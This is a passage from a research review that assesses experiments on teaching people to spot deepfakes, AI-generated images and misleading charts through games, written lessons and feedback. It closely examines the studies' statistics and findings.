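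After two weeks, players in the repeat study recognised real images about as often as the control group (79.4% against 78.7%). If the game did make people more suspicious, the effect may have been brief, but the equivalence tests at two weeks were also inconclusive.

### Confidence and willingness to share

The lessons had little effect on confidence. After the main test, participants rated how sure they were of their choices on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 68.0 in the control group, 68.2 for the game, 72.8 for plain text, 72.4 for text with pictures and 74.2 for feedback. None of these differences was significant after a correction for testing five groups. The feedback group had the highest average confidence but recognised the fewest deepfakes. Ten rounds of hearing "correct" or "incorrect" may have made people feel they had learned something without teaching them what to look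 for.

In the revised paper, Geissler and colleagues report that the game, the text with pictures and the lesson on image generators all significantly reduced people's willingness to share deepfakes. The control group was willing to share 14.7% of the deepfakes, compared with 7.7% for the game group and 6.3% for the group given text with pictures.

But the paper's methods section defines this measure as the share of all deepfakes that a participant would post, while the results section counts only the deepfakes that the participant had correctly recognised. The numbers fit only the second definition. The control group has a separate figure of 25.0% for deepfakes that people took to be real. If both figures were shares of all deepfakes, they would add up to almost 40%, yet the first version of the paper, which did count all deepfakes, gives an average of 15.6%.

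The first version also reports a different result for the game. When the researchers counted every deepfake, players would have shared 14.0% of them, not significantly less than the control group. Only the text with pictures significantly lowered this rate, to 10.4%, and that result would not be significant under the revised paper's correction for multiple tests.

Comparing groups only on the images they recognised as deepfakes can mislead, because the lessons change which images those are. Suppose someone sees ten deepfakes, recognises six and would still share one of the six as a joke, or 17%. After a lesson, the same person recognises eight. If they would never have shared the two additional pictures anyway, their rate falls to one in eight, or 12.5%, even though they would share the same picture as before.

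This problem probably does not explain the whole difference. The players recognised only slightly more deepfakes than the control group. Even if nobody wanted to share any of the extra ones, the control group's rate of 14.7% would fall only to about 13.7%, well above the players' 7.7%. The groups may also have recognised different pictures, or the lessons may have made people more reluctant to post something they knew was fake. Another possibility is that the control group included, by chance, more people who enjoy sharing fakes. That would explain why all five trained groups had lower rates than the control group, including the feedback group, which had learned nothing measurable about deepfakes.

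The repeat supports this more sceptical interpretation. The control group would have shared only 5.8% of the deepfakes it recognised, less than any group in the main experiment. The game group's rate was 2.5%, but the difference was not significant, and neither was any other immediate effect on sharing. In the main experiment, the effect had disappeared after two weeks. In the repeat, the only significant result after two weeks was that people who had read about image generators were more willing than the control group to share deepfakes they recognised.

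Participants' willingness to share an image depended more on whether they thought it was real than on which lesson they had taken. Across all groups in the main experiment, they would have shared 26% of the real images they recognised as real and 24% of the deepfakes they took to be real, but only 9% of the deepfakes they recognised as fake. Geissler and colleagues infer that better recognition is necessary for better sharing decisions. That is reasonable, but the figures may exaggerate the link because participants, unlike people scrolling through a feed, had to judge whether each image was real immediately before saying whether they would share it. Some may also have called an image real because they liked it and wanted to share it.

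### Other experiments with games and text

In *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, a University of Iowa team (Zhang, Kim and Scott, 2025) randomly assigned people to passive inoculation against political deepfake videos, active inoculation or none. The passive group read warnings about the threat and characteristics of deepfakes, while the active group played a game in which they tried to identify them, according to Zhang's article for general readers, *‘Inoculation’ helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds* (2026). Participants then watched one deepfake, in which either Joe Biden defended abortion rights or Donald Trump opposed them.

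Both the text and the game made the deepfake less credible to viewers. They also made viewers more aware of deepfakes and more willing to debunk them and look for more information. Zhang and colleagues had expected the game to work better for a medium that combines pictures and sound, but both formats helped. Zhang says it is unclear whether the effects last.

As in the results of Geissler and colleagues, the game had no clear advantage over reading. The Iowa results are more favorable to games, because players did benefit compared with people who had no training. But the experiment can't show that players became better at telling real videos from fake ones, because each participant rated only one video, which was always a deepfake.

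The Iowa team also measured belief in the video separately from agreement with its message. People who watched a deepfake that contradicted their own view of abortion agreed more with the false content than people who watched one that matched their view. This is odd, because people usually resist messages they dislike. It suggests that asking only whether viewers find a video credible can miss some of its influence on them.

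Experiments without a game help to explain which parts of a lesson matter. In *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, Huang and Hu (2025) tested warnings, practical tips and both together with people in the United States, using text, infographics and videos. The tips improved detection and made people feel more capable. As in the experiment by Geissler and colleagues, people benefited from learning specifically what to look for.

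Even good tips may not help people spot a convincing deepfake. In *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos*, Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025) showed 1,361 people in Switzerland ten-second clips, some of them high-quality deepfakes. Participants struggled to tell the fakes from the real clips by sight. A brief lesson had no direct effect, though its effect did depend on people's media literacy and earlier experience with deepfakes. If the visible errors are too subtle for a short lesson to help, turning that lesson into a game is unlikely to help either.

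A longer lesson might help people spot AI-generated images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), an expert spent 30 minutes taking intelligence analysts through a slide deck on how to recognise such images. The analysts judged 40 images before the talk and another 40 afterwards, and they became better at telling real images from AI-generated ones. Analysts have a professional reason to pay attention, so the public might learn less from the same talk.

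The slides came from a written guide, and the training had no points, timer or story. It lasted about as long as an escape room, whereas the game that Geissler and colleagues tested had five 30-second rounds. They recommend testing longer, more involved games and giving every format the same amount of time.

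## Do the visual clues that games teach still work on current AI images?

The faces puzzle in *The Euphorigen Investigation* (2021) relies on clues such as mismatched accessories and extra teeth. Face generators of that time often made such mistakes, but newer programs make fewer or different ones. In recent experiments, people recognised between 25% and 89% of AI-generated items, depending on which program made the items and how the researchers chose them.

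### Where visual clues come from

Many early AI faces came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, explain that a GAN consists of two competing networks. One generates pictures of faces, and the other classifies pictures as generated or real. The first improves using feedback from the second, so its faces look more real over time. It has to learn from its training photographs, rather than from programmed rules, that earrings come in pairs and people have four upper incisors. It makes more mistakes with details that vary a lot, such as jewellery and backgrounds.

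Popular image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion use a different method, called diffusion. They start with random noise and remove it step by step until they have a picture that fits a written description. They produce whole scenes, so they can also get hands, lettering and shadows wrong. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) trained intelligence analysts to recognise AI images, and the analysts noticed floating chair seats and doors that opened onto empty space.

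These mistakes become rarer as developers improve their programs. In a GAN, the training itself reduces them, because the first network learns to avoid any flaw that the second one detects. People who post fakes can also discard images with visible mistakes. In AIhub's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), the psychologist Amy Dawel attributes the limited success of lessons about sixth fingers and odd earrings to both the improved programs and this selection.

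Research on passport fraud shows that training can fail when obvious flaws are removed from fake images. Fraudsters can blend two people's faces into one photograph so that both can use the same passport. Gray and colleagues cite a study in which training helped people detect blends with blurred hair and jawlines. In another study, researchers removed those flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin, but the training had no effect.

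### How an extra finger stops being useful

The malformed hand is probably the best-known clue to an AI image. To see how this clue loses its value, suppose that an early generator draws a visibly wrong hand in 40 of every 100 pictures, and that one real photograph in 100 also seems to show one, perhaps because of an odd angle. If half the pictures someone sees are fake, 40 of every 41 that seem to show a wrong hand will be fake.

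Now suppose that a new version gets the hands wrong in only two of every 100 pictures. A wrong hand then indicates a fake two times out of three, but a normal hand is almost no evidence that a picture is real, since 98 of every 100 fakes have normal hands too. Someone who still relies on the rule they learned in a game will accept almost every fake.

These numbers are invented, but studies of viewers also suggest that checking hands has limited value. Before training, the analysts in Kamali and colleagues' study mentioned anatomy in 58% of their comments on why a picture looked fake. Training raised their accuracy on portraits by about 40 percentage points but produced no significant gain on full-body pictures. Kamali and colleagues suggest that the analysts already knew to check hands and bodies, which close-up portraits mostly leave out, and that the training taught them to also notice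 waxy skin and excessive detail. The study had only 32 analysts, so its results for each type of picture are uncertain.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, asked people which clues they had used. Among those who took the test on a phone, people who mentioned texture scored 4.0 points higher than others, after adjustment for age, sex and the other clues. The difference was 2.4 points for a painting-like appearance and 1.9 for a general feeling. The other common clues had no reliable link with accuracy. Texture and a painted look may be more useful than hands for identifying AI portraits made in 2025, but developers can make those features more realistic too.

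### How often people recognise current fakes

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers, Diel and colleagues found that people's ability to detect deepfakes was close to chance. Those papers tested older material, and newer results vary much more.

The best results come from Kim and Kim, who tested 1,664 people on portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 had produced in July 2025. On average, participants judged 85.2% of the pictures correctly. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports accuracy of 80.4% for ChatGPT-4o images and 88.9% for Imagen 3 images. Accuracy fell with each year of age, by about 0.6 points among phone users and 0.2 points among computer users.

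In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to tell real pictures of men and women from AI-generated ones. Their average accuracy was only 54%. The fakes came from Midjourney v7, and Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. This made the test harder than one with typical AI images, but Pavão argues that people who share fakes also pick the most realistic ones. Accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%, so a different selection of pictures could have produced a very different average.

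*DF26* (2026) is a collection of real videos of people speaking and AI-generated ones from several video generators. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips to about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers recognised 52.6% of the fakes in this collection, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two collections made with older methods such as face-swapping. The table shows the share of fakes they recognised from each of the newer generators. Some generators made videos only from a written description, while others also made them from the first frame of a real video.

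| Generator | Released | Made from text | Made from a real first frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | January 2026 | 76.5% | Not tested |
| Wan 2.6 | December 2025 | 75.2% | Not tested |
| Kling 3.0 | February 2026 | 58.5% | Not tested |
| Wan 2.2 | July 2025 | 52.1% | 33.6% |
| Veo 3.1 | January 2026 | 47.5% | Not tested |
| LTX 2.3 | March 2026 | 45.4% | 25.2% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | November 2025 | 42.7% | 46.0% |

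The students did clearly better than guessing, judging about 64% of all clips correctly. They labelled 52.6% of the fakes as fake, a result that Shykula and colleagues understate as "barely above chance". The students labelled only 24% of the real clips as fake, so if they had seen no difference, they would have labelled about 24% of the fakes as fake too. Only the LTX 2.3 clips made from a real first frame were, in effect, impossible to tell from real footage.

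Fakes from newer generators are not always harder to detect. Grok Imagine 1.0 and Veo 3.1 came out in the same month, but the students recognised far more of the Grok videos as fake. Fakes made with some older face-swapping methods also fooled them more than half the time.

Two other video studies found similar overall accuracy. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people correctly judged 60% of clips, some real and some generated by Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE. They often mistook real nature scenes for AI. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) had 20 reviewers judge videos of crises, with "uncertain" as a third option. They recognised 60.3% of the AI-generated videos, but only 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, and labelled 22.8% of the real videos as generated.

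### What training on faces achieves

Gray and colleagues tested a five-minute lesson on ordinary viewers and "super-recognizers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Participants saw six AI faces with their flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth. They then judged ten faces, with feedback after each, and saw the flawed examples again. The AI faces came from StyleGAN3, a GAN.

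Without training, ordinary viewers identified 31% of the AI faces, and super-recognizers 41%. Ordinary viewers did worse than guessing because they tended to judge the AI faces more real than the photographs. Gray and colleagues cite a theory that GANs produce unusually average faces, which seem familiar and therefore real.

In separate groups that took the lesson before the test, ordinary viewers recognised 51% of the AI faces and super-recognizers 64%. But the trained ordinary viewers were still no better than chance at telling AI faces from real ones, and their scores imply that they labelled about half of the real faces fake. In another experiment, people saw an AI face beside a real one and had to pick the fake, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Training raised accuracy from 42% to 48% among ordinary viewers and from 54% to 64% among super-recognizers.

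Dawel's team at the Australian National University taught people to attend to overall qualities that distinguish AI faces from human ones, instead of looking for individual flaws. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, according to Child Mags, a parenting website, and a Canadian laboratory obtained equally strong results. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* reports that the training also worked online. These qualities may remain useful for longer than flaws such as a misplaced tooth, because someone can't remove them by discarding a few bad pictures. They may still depend on the generator, though, and these faces also came from StyleGAN3, which dates from 2021.

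Kamali and colleagues used more varied pictures, made with Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly. Their 30-minute talk raised the analysts' accuracy by 9 percentage points from 72%, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points. Before the talk, the analysts were about as accurate as members of the public in an earlier study, so their profession gave them no obvious advantage. The pictures dated from 2024, and the researchers did not check whether the improvement lasted.

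### Does training carry over to a new generator?

We can't tell from these training studies whether the clues still work on current AI images, because the studies tested people on images from the same generators that supplied the training examples. Geissler and colleagues also included images from other generators when they tested written lessons and a game, but many of the viral images in those tests dated from 2023.

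The skill may not transfer well to current AI images. Kim and Kim warn that clues from GAN faces may not work on newer kinds of generator. Researchers disagree even about how the clues changed between StyleGAN2 and its successor, StyleGAN3. Gray and colleagues think StyleGAN3 faces are harder to detect, and cite the lower scores in their own study. Kamali and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which the StyleGAN3 faces had more obvious flaws. The two studies used different selections of faces, which may matter as much as the software version.

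Training detection software on one generator's videos can have unpredictable effects on how well it detects videos from others. Shykula and colleagues retrained a detector on videos from a single generator and tested it on others, using a measure on which 50 means guessing and 100 is perfect. Training on HunyuanVideo 1.5 raised the detector's score on Grok Imagine from 66.5 to 96.8 but barely changed its score on Kling 3.0. Training on LTX 2.3 lowered its average score across all the generators. People learn differently from software, but a game designer can't assume that practice on one generator will help with the next. A fair test of a game would include images from a generator that its players have never practised on.

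### Are people getting harder to fool?

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a Swiss-based consortium of more than 500 researchers, is more optimistic about AI images. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, two of its scientists, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), write that people "are becoming harder to fool with AI-generated images". They consider AI-written text the more immediate danger because people often find false machine-written text more believable than the truth.

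Their claims come from the panel's report, *Confronting Misinformation Produced by Generative AI*, a meta-analysis of 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. The panel looked at how accurate and credible people find AI-generated misinformation, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. The detection studies measure discernment, which doesn't necessarily improve when people become more suspicious of everything. People can therefore grow more doubtful about AI images and still be poor at detecting the newest ones.

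The trend may also depend on which fakes people have in mind. Valenzuela and Herasimenka say people now ridicule fakes such as seven-fingered hands and the AI image "Shrimp Jesus". But they also describe how in March 2026 Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv.

More realistic images could weaken this scepticism. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, showed 212 people in the United States Midjourney images paired with invented headlines. Participants rated how realistic the images were and how much they believed the headlines, both from 0 to 10. Each additional point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief in the false headline. This correlation doesn't prove that the realism caused the belief.

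The panel's warning about text matters for game designers in any case, because players can't use visual clues such as hands and shadows to spot written falsehoods.

### Checking the source instead of the picture

Another approach is to teach players to find out where a picture came from and whether other evidence supports it. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated image of serious damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues report that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, and 32 services were late. The inspection could show whether the bridge was damaged, however realistic the image was.

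Most people can't inspect a bridge, but they can look for reports from other sources. They can also try a reverse image search, which *Escape Fake* teaches, or look for content credentials, a signed record attached to a file that can show which camera or program produced it. A reverse image search may reveal that a photograph is years old, but there are no earlier copies to find of a newly generated picture or a new photograph. A file without credentials may be fake, or it may come from a camera that doesn't add them.

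The evidence that checking sources helps people is mixed and mostly concerns news stories. Kamali and colleagues cite a study by Guess and colleagues (2020) of Facebook's tips for spotting false news, which included checking sources. The tips improved Americans' ability to tell mainstream news from false news by 26.5%, but the effect did not last. Kamali and colleagues also cite Aslett and colleagues (2024), who found that searching online to check a false story can make people believe it more. A game therefore needs to teach players to judge search results as well as to search.

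Thinking about what a picture proves may slightly reduce people's belief in false headlines. Guo and colleagues had participants rate how realistic each image was and how much evidence it provided for its headline before judging the headline. Their average belief in false headlines was 4.14 out of 10, compared with 4.41 in a group that had not rated the images. Belief in true headlines was about the same in both groups. The researchers ran the groups as separate experiments, so differences between the participants may explain part of the effect.

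Time is a serious obstacle to any kind of checking. Pavão's participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each picture, and their quick answers were close to random. The intelligence analysts spent 27 seconds looking at each picture. At that rate, someone who scrolled past 200 pictures would need an hour and a half to examine them all, without searching for any sources. Players could realistically use these methods only on a few pictures, such as those they are about to share.

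Asking a chatbot is quicker, but it may give the wrong answer. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, in which most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves. Some AI models outperform young adults on the 2025 portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, but they may not do as well on newer images. On the *DF26* videos, several specialised detectors did little better than guessing.

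## Can a game teach people to see through misleading charts?

Experiments show that practice helps people read the kinds of distorted chart they have practised on, but the skill carries over poorly to other kinds. Many misleading charts on social media also contain no distortion at all. Charts still look like a better subject for a game than the malformed hands in AI images, because the tricks in charts change more slowly than the flaws in AI images. *Misinformed by Visualization* (2022), a study of charts that people had labelled as misleading, notes that Darrell Huff's *How to Lie with Statistics* contained distorted newspaper charts in the 1950s. A reader who learned from Huff to check the axis could still use that skill today.

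### Five ways a chart can mislead

The best-known trick is cutting off the vertical axis. The statistician Edward Tufte proposed measuring how much a chart exaggerates with a "lie factor", the size of the effect shown in the chart divided by its size in the data. An accurate chart has a lie factor of 1.

Suppose a bar chart compares 100 with 104 and its axis starts at 98. The bars are 2 and 6 units tall, so the chart shows a rise of 200%. The real rise is 4%. The lie factor is the rise shown divided by the real rise, which is 50 here. For any chart with two bars, the lie factor equals the first value divided by its distance from the start of the axis, in this case 100 divided by 2. If the axis started at 90, the factor would be 10.

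A cumulative chart adds each period's figure to all the earlier ones, so the total keeps rising even when sales are falling. The discussion kit that Loki's Loop provides for *The Euphorigen Investigation* illustrates this with a cumulative chart of iPhone sales and a redrawn chart of quarterly sales, which shows the declines. If a hypothetical company sells 50, 40 and 30 phones in successive quarters, its cumulative sales are 50, 90 and 120. Each bar's height matches its number, so the lie factor is 1, but the chart hides a 40% fall in quarterly sales.

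Charts with two vertical axes can make the larger of two numbers look smaller. *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023) describes a chart of Covid-19 cases in Kansas that someone posted on Twitter to argue for masks. Counties with mask mandates had more cases per 100,000 people than the other counties, but their line was lower on the chart because the two lines used different axes. The axis for the mandate counties ran from 15 to 25, and the axis for the others ran from 4 to 14. On those scales, a rate of 20 in the mandate counties appears lower than a rate of 10 elsewhere.

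A chart can also mislead by showing only the dates that suit an argument. Another post compared American Covid-19 cases in July and August 2020, before there was a vaccine, with the same weeks of 2021. Cases were higher in August 2021, and the author concluded that vaccination had failed. The chart left out the sharp fall in cases in the spring of 2021, during the vaccination campaign.

A chart's title can claim something that the data don't support. An accurate chart of rising ice cream sales and rising drownings becomes misleading under the title "Ice cream causes drowning". Lisnic and colleagues cite research in which people remembered a chart's title better than the information in the chart.

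Tufte's measure reliably detects only cut-off axes. It also applies to three-dimensional pie charts and to icons that grow in both height and width, but a chart that shows only selected dates or has a false title can still get a perfect score.

### Does it help to know about the trick?

*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies of bar charts whose vertical axis starts above zero. People judged the differences in these charts to be larger than when the axis started at zero, even after the researchers had taught them about the effect. Across all five studies, 83.5% of participants showed the effect. Those who were better at reading graphs in general were no less susceptible. PhD students in quantitative subjects were also affected, though slightly less than humanities students when nobody had warned them.

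One reason may be that people can read the numbers correctly and still get the wrong impression. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (2019) found that cut-off axes made differences look bigger even when participants reported the values accurately. This happened in different types of chart, including charts that clearly marked the break in the axis. Players could therefore spot many cut-off axes in a game without much change in how big the differences look to them.

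The effect of a cut-off axis depends on what people have to do with the chart. Long and Kay (2024) identify situations where it doesn't make people worse at judging the difference or the percentage change between two bars. *Misleading graphs in context* tested line charts about a made-up subject and found them less misleading than expected. It also cites an earlier study in which a deceptive chart hardly affected communication students.

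A cut-off axis is sometimes appropriate. A chart of body temperature that started at zero would make a dangerous fever look like a nearly flat line. A player who learns to reject every chart whose axis starts above zero will reject some good ones.

### Practice with the right answer

Practice with feedback has had better results than warnings. In *Digitally Training Graph Viewers against Misleading Bar Charts*, Ramly, Sen and colleagues (2021) had online workers estimate how many times larger one bar's value was than another's. In one example, 56 tourists visited Island A and 81 visited Island B, and workers had to estimate how many ferries Island B needed if Island A needed one. The answer is about 1.4, but the axis was cut off so that Island B's bar was 5.2 times as tall as Island A's.

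The 72 workers in the analysis each judged 80 charts. After 20 charts without feedback, they alternated between 30 training charts and 30 test charts. The researchers divided them into four groups of 18:

- One group saw the true ratio after each training chart.
- Another also saw the true ratio, but practised on a sequence of charts that a computer model had chosen to speed up learning.
- A third group read the same hint every time, which told them to pay attention to where the vertical axis starts.
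- The control group received no feedback.

Before training, people's estimates were closer to the ratio of the bars' heights than to the true ratio. Showing them the true ratio reduced their average error from 0.99 to 0.42 by the second half of the test, and the specially chosen sequence did about as well (0.91 to 0.39). The control group's error barely changed. The hint reduced error only from 0.89 to 0.71, which was not a significant improvement over the control group, but with 18 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Most of the learning happened within the first 15 training charts.

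Ramly and colleagues tested people only during the training session, so the experiment can't show how long the improvement lasted. Every chart exaggerated the difference, so people could have reduced their errors just by getting into the habit of guessing lower, which would have made them worse at reading accurate charts.

Researchers from the same university later tested whether such training carries over to other tricks. In *Perceptually Training Viewers against Misleading Data Visualizations with Informative feedback* (Rho, Rau and colleagues, 2025), 248 students practised for about 20 minutes on 45 charts: bar charts with cut-off axes, line charts with upside-down axes, and three-dimensional pie charts. They answered simple questions, such as which slice was largest. One group received no feedback, and another learned only whether each answer was right and that the chart was misleading.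 A third group also read the correct answer and an explanation of the trick, and a fourth saw the trick marked in red beside a corrected chart.

The table shows the average share of correct answers on misleading charts before and after practice. The new types included line charts with cut-off axes, charts with two vertical axes, and three-dimensional bar charts.

| Feedback during practice | Practised types, before | Practised types, after | New types, before | New types, after |
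|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 71.0% | 56.1% | 54.6% |
| Right or wrong | 48.3% | 82.5% | 54.8% | 55.1% |
| Written explanation | 42.7% | 83.8% | 52.9% | 57.4% |
| Marked and corrected chart | 46.1% | 84.6% | 53.3% | 56.1% |

All three kinds of feedback worked on the types of chart students had practised, and accuracy did not differ significantly among the three. Even the group without feedback improved by 20 points, so a study without a comparison group would have overstated the effect of the feedback.

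The results for new types of misleading chart are much weaker. Feedback helped only with three-dimensional pie charts that had a slice pulled out, which looked a lot like the practice charts. Students who had practised on bar charts with cut-off axes did not get better at reading line charts with the same trick. They seem to have learned to read particular kinds of chart rather than to check the axis on any chart. Rho and colleagues also tested students only straight after the training.

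These results differ from those of the deepfake experiment by Geissler and colleagues, in which telling people "correct" or "incorrect" produced no measurable learning. A likely reason is that a chart usually contains the information needed to correct a mistake. Someone told that their answer was wrong can check the axis again and work out why, but someone who mistook a synthetic face for a real one may find no clues on a second look. Chart puzzles may therefore need less explanation than image puzzles, as long as players find out the right answer.

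### Showing people the corrected chart

A game can also show players an accurate version of each misleading chart. In *Debunking misleading graphs effectively*, Wijnker, Burger and colleagues (2026) tested this with 130 Dutch people aged 16 to 25 who were in vocational education or had recently left it. Participants rated the difference between two quantities on a scale from 0 ("very small") to 100 ("very big"). They first saw a mix of accurate and misleading charts, then corrected versions of the misleading ones, and finally a new mix.

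Participants rated the corrected charts about 10 points lower than the misleading originals. This shows that correcting a chart helps, but not that participants learned to read misleading charts. Their ratings of new charts are a better test of learning. At the start, participants rated misleading charts 8.4 points higher than accurate charts of the same data. After they had seen the corrections, the gap on new charts was 6.0 points. The 2.4-point improvement is small, and the researchers estimated the two gaps separately, so it could be due to chance. Everyone saw corrections, so there was no comparison group to show the effect of repeated rating alone.

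An earlier experiment by the same group gives some idea of how long the learning lasts. When 441 American adults rated bar charts, cut-off axes initially raised their ratings by an average of 32 points. After corrections, new misleading charts raised them by 28 points. The effect was still 28 points a week later among the 400 people who returned, so the improvement lasted, though most of the exaggeration remained.

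Wijnker and colleagues also asked ten vocational students to think aloud as they looked at charts. At first, many noticed that an axis didn't start at zero but drew no conclusion from it. After seeing the corrections, the students spotted almost all the cut-off axes in bar charts and called them misleading, and some sounded triumphant. A game could easily reward this kind of discovery, but the survey suggests that noticing a trick may help players name it more than it improves their impression of the data.

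### Most misleading posts use ordinary charts

Lisnic and colleagues examined 9,958 English-language Twitter posts from the Covid-19 pandemic that contained charts. Most chart researchers start with a collection of bad charts, but this sample included charts whether or not anyone had complained about them. About 88% of the posts had charts that broke none of the common design rules. Only 1.2% had a cut-off axis, and 5.4% had two vertical axes.

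Of these posts, 1,539 used a chart to argue for an opinion, such as support for vaccines or opposition to lockdowns. Reasoning errors appeared in 62% of the posts that supported public health measures and 95% of those that opposed them. Posts with reasoning errors were no more likely than others to contain a badly designed chart (11% versus 13%). The author had misread the chart itself in only ten posts.

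People usually went wrong by drawing bad conclusions from accurate charts. Many saw two things happen at around the same time and assumed that one had caused the other. One person marked the start of Uruguay's vaccination campaign on a chart of cases and blamed the vaccine for the rise that followed. Others picked a country that suited their argument, often Sweden, or set their own threshold for what counted as serious. One argued that Covid-19 wasn't a significant problem because it had caused "only" 1 in 23 British deaths.

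Readers cannot detect some of these errors from the chart alone. A widely shared chart from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed that most people infected in an outbreak in Massachusetts had been vaccinated. To judge whether vaccination lowered the risk, readers also needed to know how many people in the area were vaccinated. Suppose 900 people in a town of 1,000 are vaccinated and 18 of them fall ill, along with 5 of the 100 others. Vaccinated people make up 78% of the cases, although their risk is 2%, compared with 5% for everyone else.

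In 58% of the posts that argued for an opinion, the chart was a screenshot from a reputable source such as a government or news outlet. Advice to check where a picture comes from would not help much here, because the source is real and its data may be accurate.

The study covers one subject on one platform, and a single researcher labelled the full set of posts. Lisnic and colleagues also counted a post as misleading only if its own text contained a reasoning error. A chart with a cut-off axis and a neutral comment could have misled thousands of readers without being counted. The results therefore show how people argue with charts, but not that cut-off axes are harmless.

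### Spotting a bad axis or judging a claim

A puzzle about axes is easy to design because it has a definite answer, but the trick it teaches players to spot appeared in only about 1 in 80 of the posts. In *Euphorigen*, players pick out misleading titles on bar charts. This requires them to judge whether a title fits the data, which is closer to what people need to do on social media.

Even so, titles are only part of the problem. In the Twitter posts, 153 charts had a title that took a side, while about ten times as many posts took a side in their text. People mostly added their claims above the chart or wrote them on it. A more realistic puzzle would show players one accurate chart with several posts about it and ask which claims the data support. It could also ask what else they would need to know, which for the Massachusetts outbreak would be the share of the population that was vaccinated.

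Such puzzles are harder to mark fairly. When Lisnic and colleagues asked four people to rate how deceptive 400 of the posts were, their agreement score was 0.24, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Such ratings usually need a score of at least 0.67 to be considered reliable. The raters noticed different features, and their own views of the pandemic influenced them. Game designers would do better to ask players whether a specific conclusion follows from the data than whether a chart is "misleading" in general.

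Existing collections of misleading charts may lead game designers to choose easier puzzles. *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) introduces Misviz, a collection for training software to detect 12 kinds of misleading chart. Its creators deliberately left out charts that break no design rule and mislead only when paired with a particular claim. This makes the software's task clearer, but a game based on Misviz would omit the problem that Lisnic and colleagues found most often.

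### What chart games ask players to do

Several games teach people how charts work without asking them to judge claims. *The State of the Art in Visualization Literacy* (2025), a survey of research on teaching people to read and make charts, describes *Guess-Vis?*, in which a player identifies a type of chart by asking questions about its features, and *Iguanodon*, a code-breaking game about how to build charts. These games may help players notice an axis or a colour scale, but a person can understand every part of a chart and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

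*Can You Trust This Chart?* (Keck, 2026) presents a workshop game about deceptive charts for groups of 8 to 30 people, lasting 75 to 90 minutes. A facilitator first spends 15 minutes explaining how a chart can mislead at each stage, from the choice of data to the wording of the message. Teams of two to four then turn small sets of data into charts, either by sketching or by giving instructions to an AI tool. They must represent the data accurately when playing "Data Analyst" and try to mislead when playing "Data Manipulator".

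The teams then swap charts and become detectives. They place each chart on a line from faithful to misleading and mark any tricks they find. The creators then reveal what they intended and the instructions they gave the AI tool. The detectives earn a point for each chart they classified correctly, and the session ends with a discussion.

Like *Bad News*, the game is a form of active inoculation. It also includes accurate charts, so a team that distrusts everything will lose points. The game allows for charts that mislead by accident. One team meant to make an accurate chart of Austrian cities but chose colours that implied a ranking. When creators recognise a mistake like this, they add a red border to the card that shows their intention.

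Keck tried the game with 32 bachelor's students and 18 master's students on data visualisation courses. Almost all of them used AI tools, and teams made more misleading charts than accurate ones. The tools sometimes revealed the trick in the chart's title. They also made unintended errors. One chart showed carbon dioxide emissions for electric cars, although the data listed them as zero, and the detectives caught the mistake.

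The students found it hardest to detect when a chart left out some of the data, because they had to compare it with the full set of figures, which the game gave to every team. Someone who sees a chart on social media would have to find the missing figures first, and would need a reason to look for them.

Keck reports that both groups were good at identifying misleading charts overall, but gives no detection rates. The students took no test before or after the game, and there was no comparison group. Several said that playing detective made them look at charts more critically. The students had chosen to study charts, yet the bachelor's students still struggled to sort the tricks by stage. The trials show that the game is playable and gets people talking, but they didn't measure how much anyone learned.

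*Purrsuasion* is an open-source game about what to reveal and what to withhold in a chart. In *Investigating Ethical Data Communication with Purrsuasion* (2026), students who received other players' charts often struggled to work out what the makers intended, and based their trust on whether a chart was useful for their task. Judging charts this way would not protect them from a selective chart that supports an argument they already want to make.

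No study found for this report measured what people share, or say they would share, after playing a chart game. The experiments by Ramly, Rho and Wijnker and their colleagues measured how people read charts, and Keck observed how students made and classified them. Better chart reading may not reduce the sharing of misleading charts, since almost none of the people who used charts to argue on Twitter had misread them.

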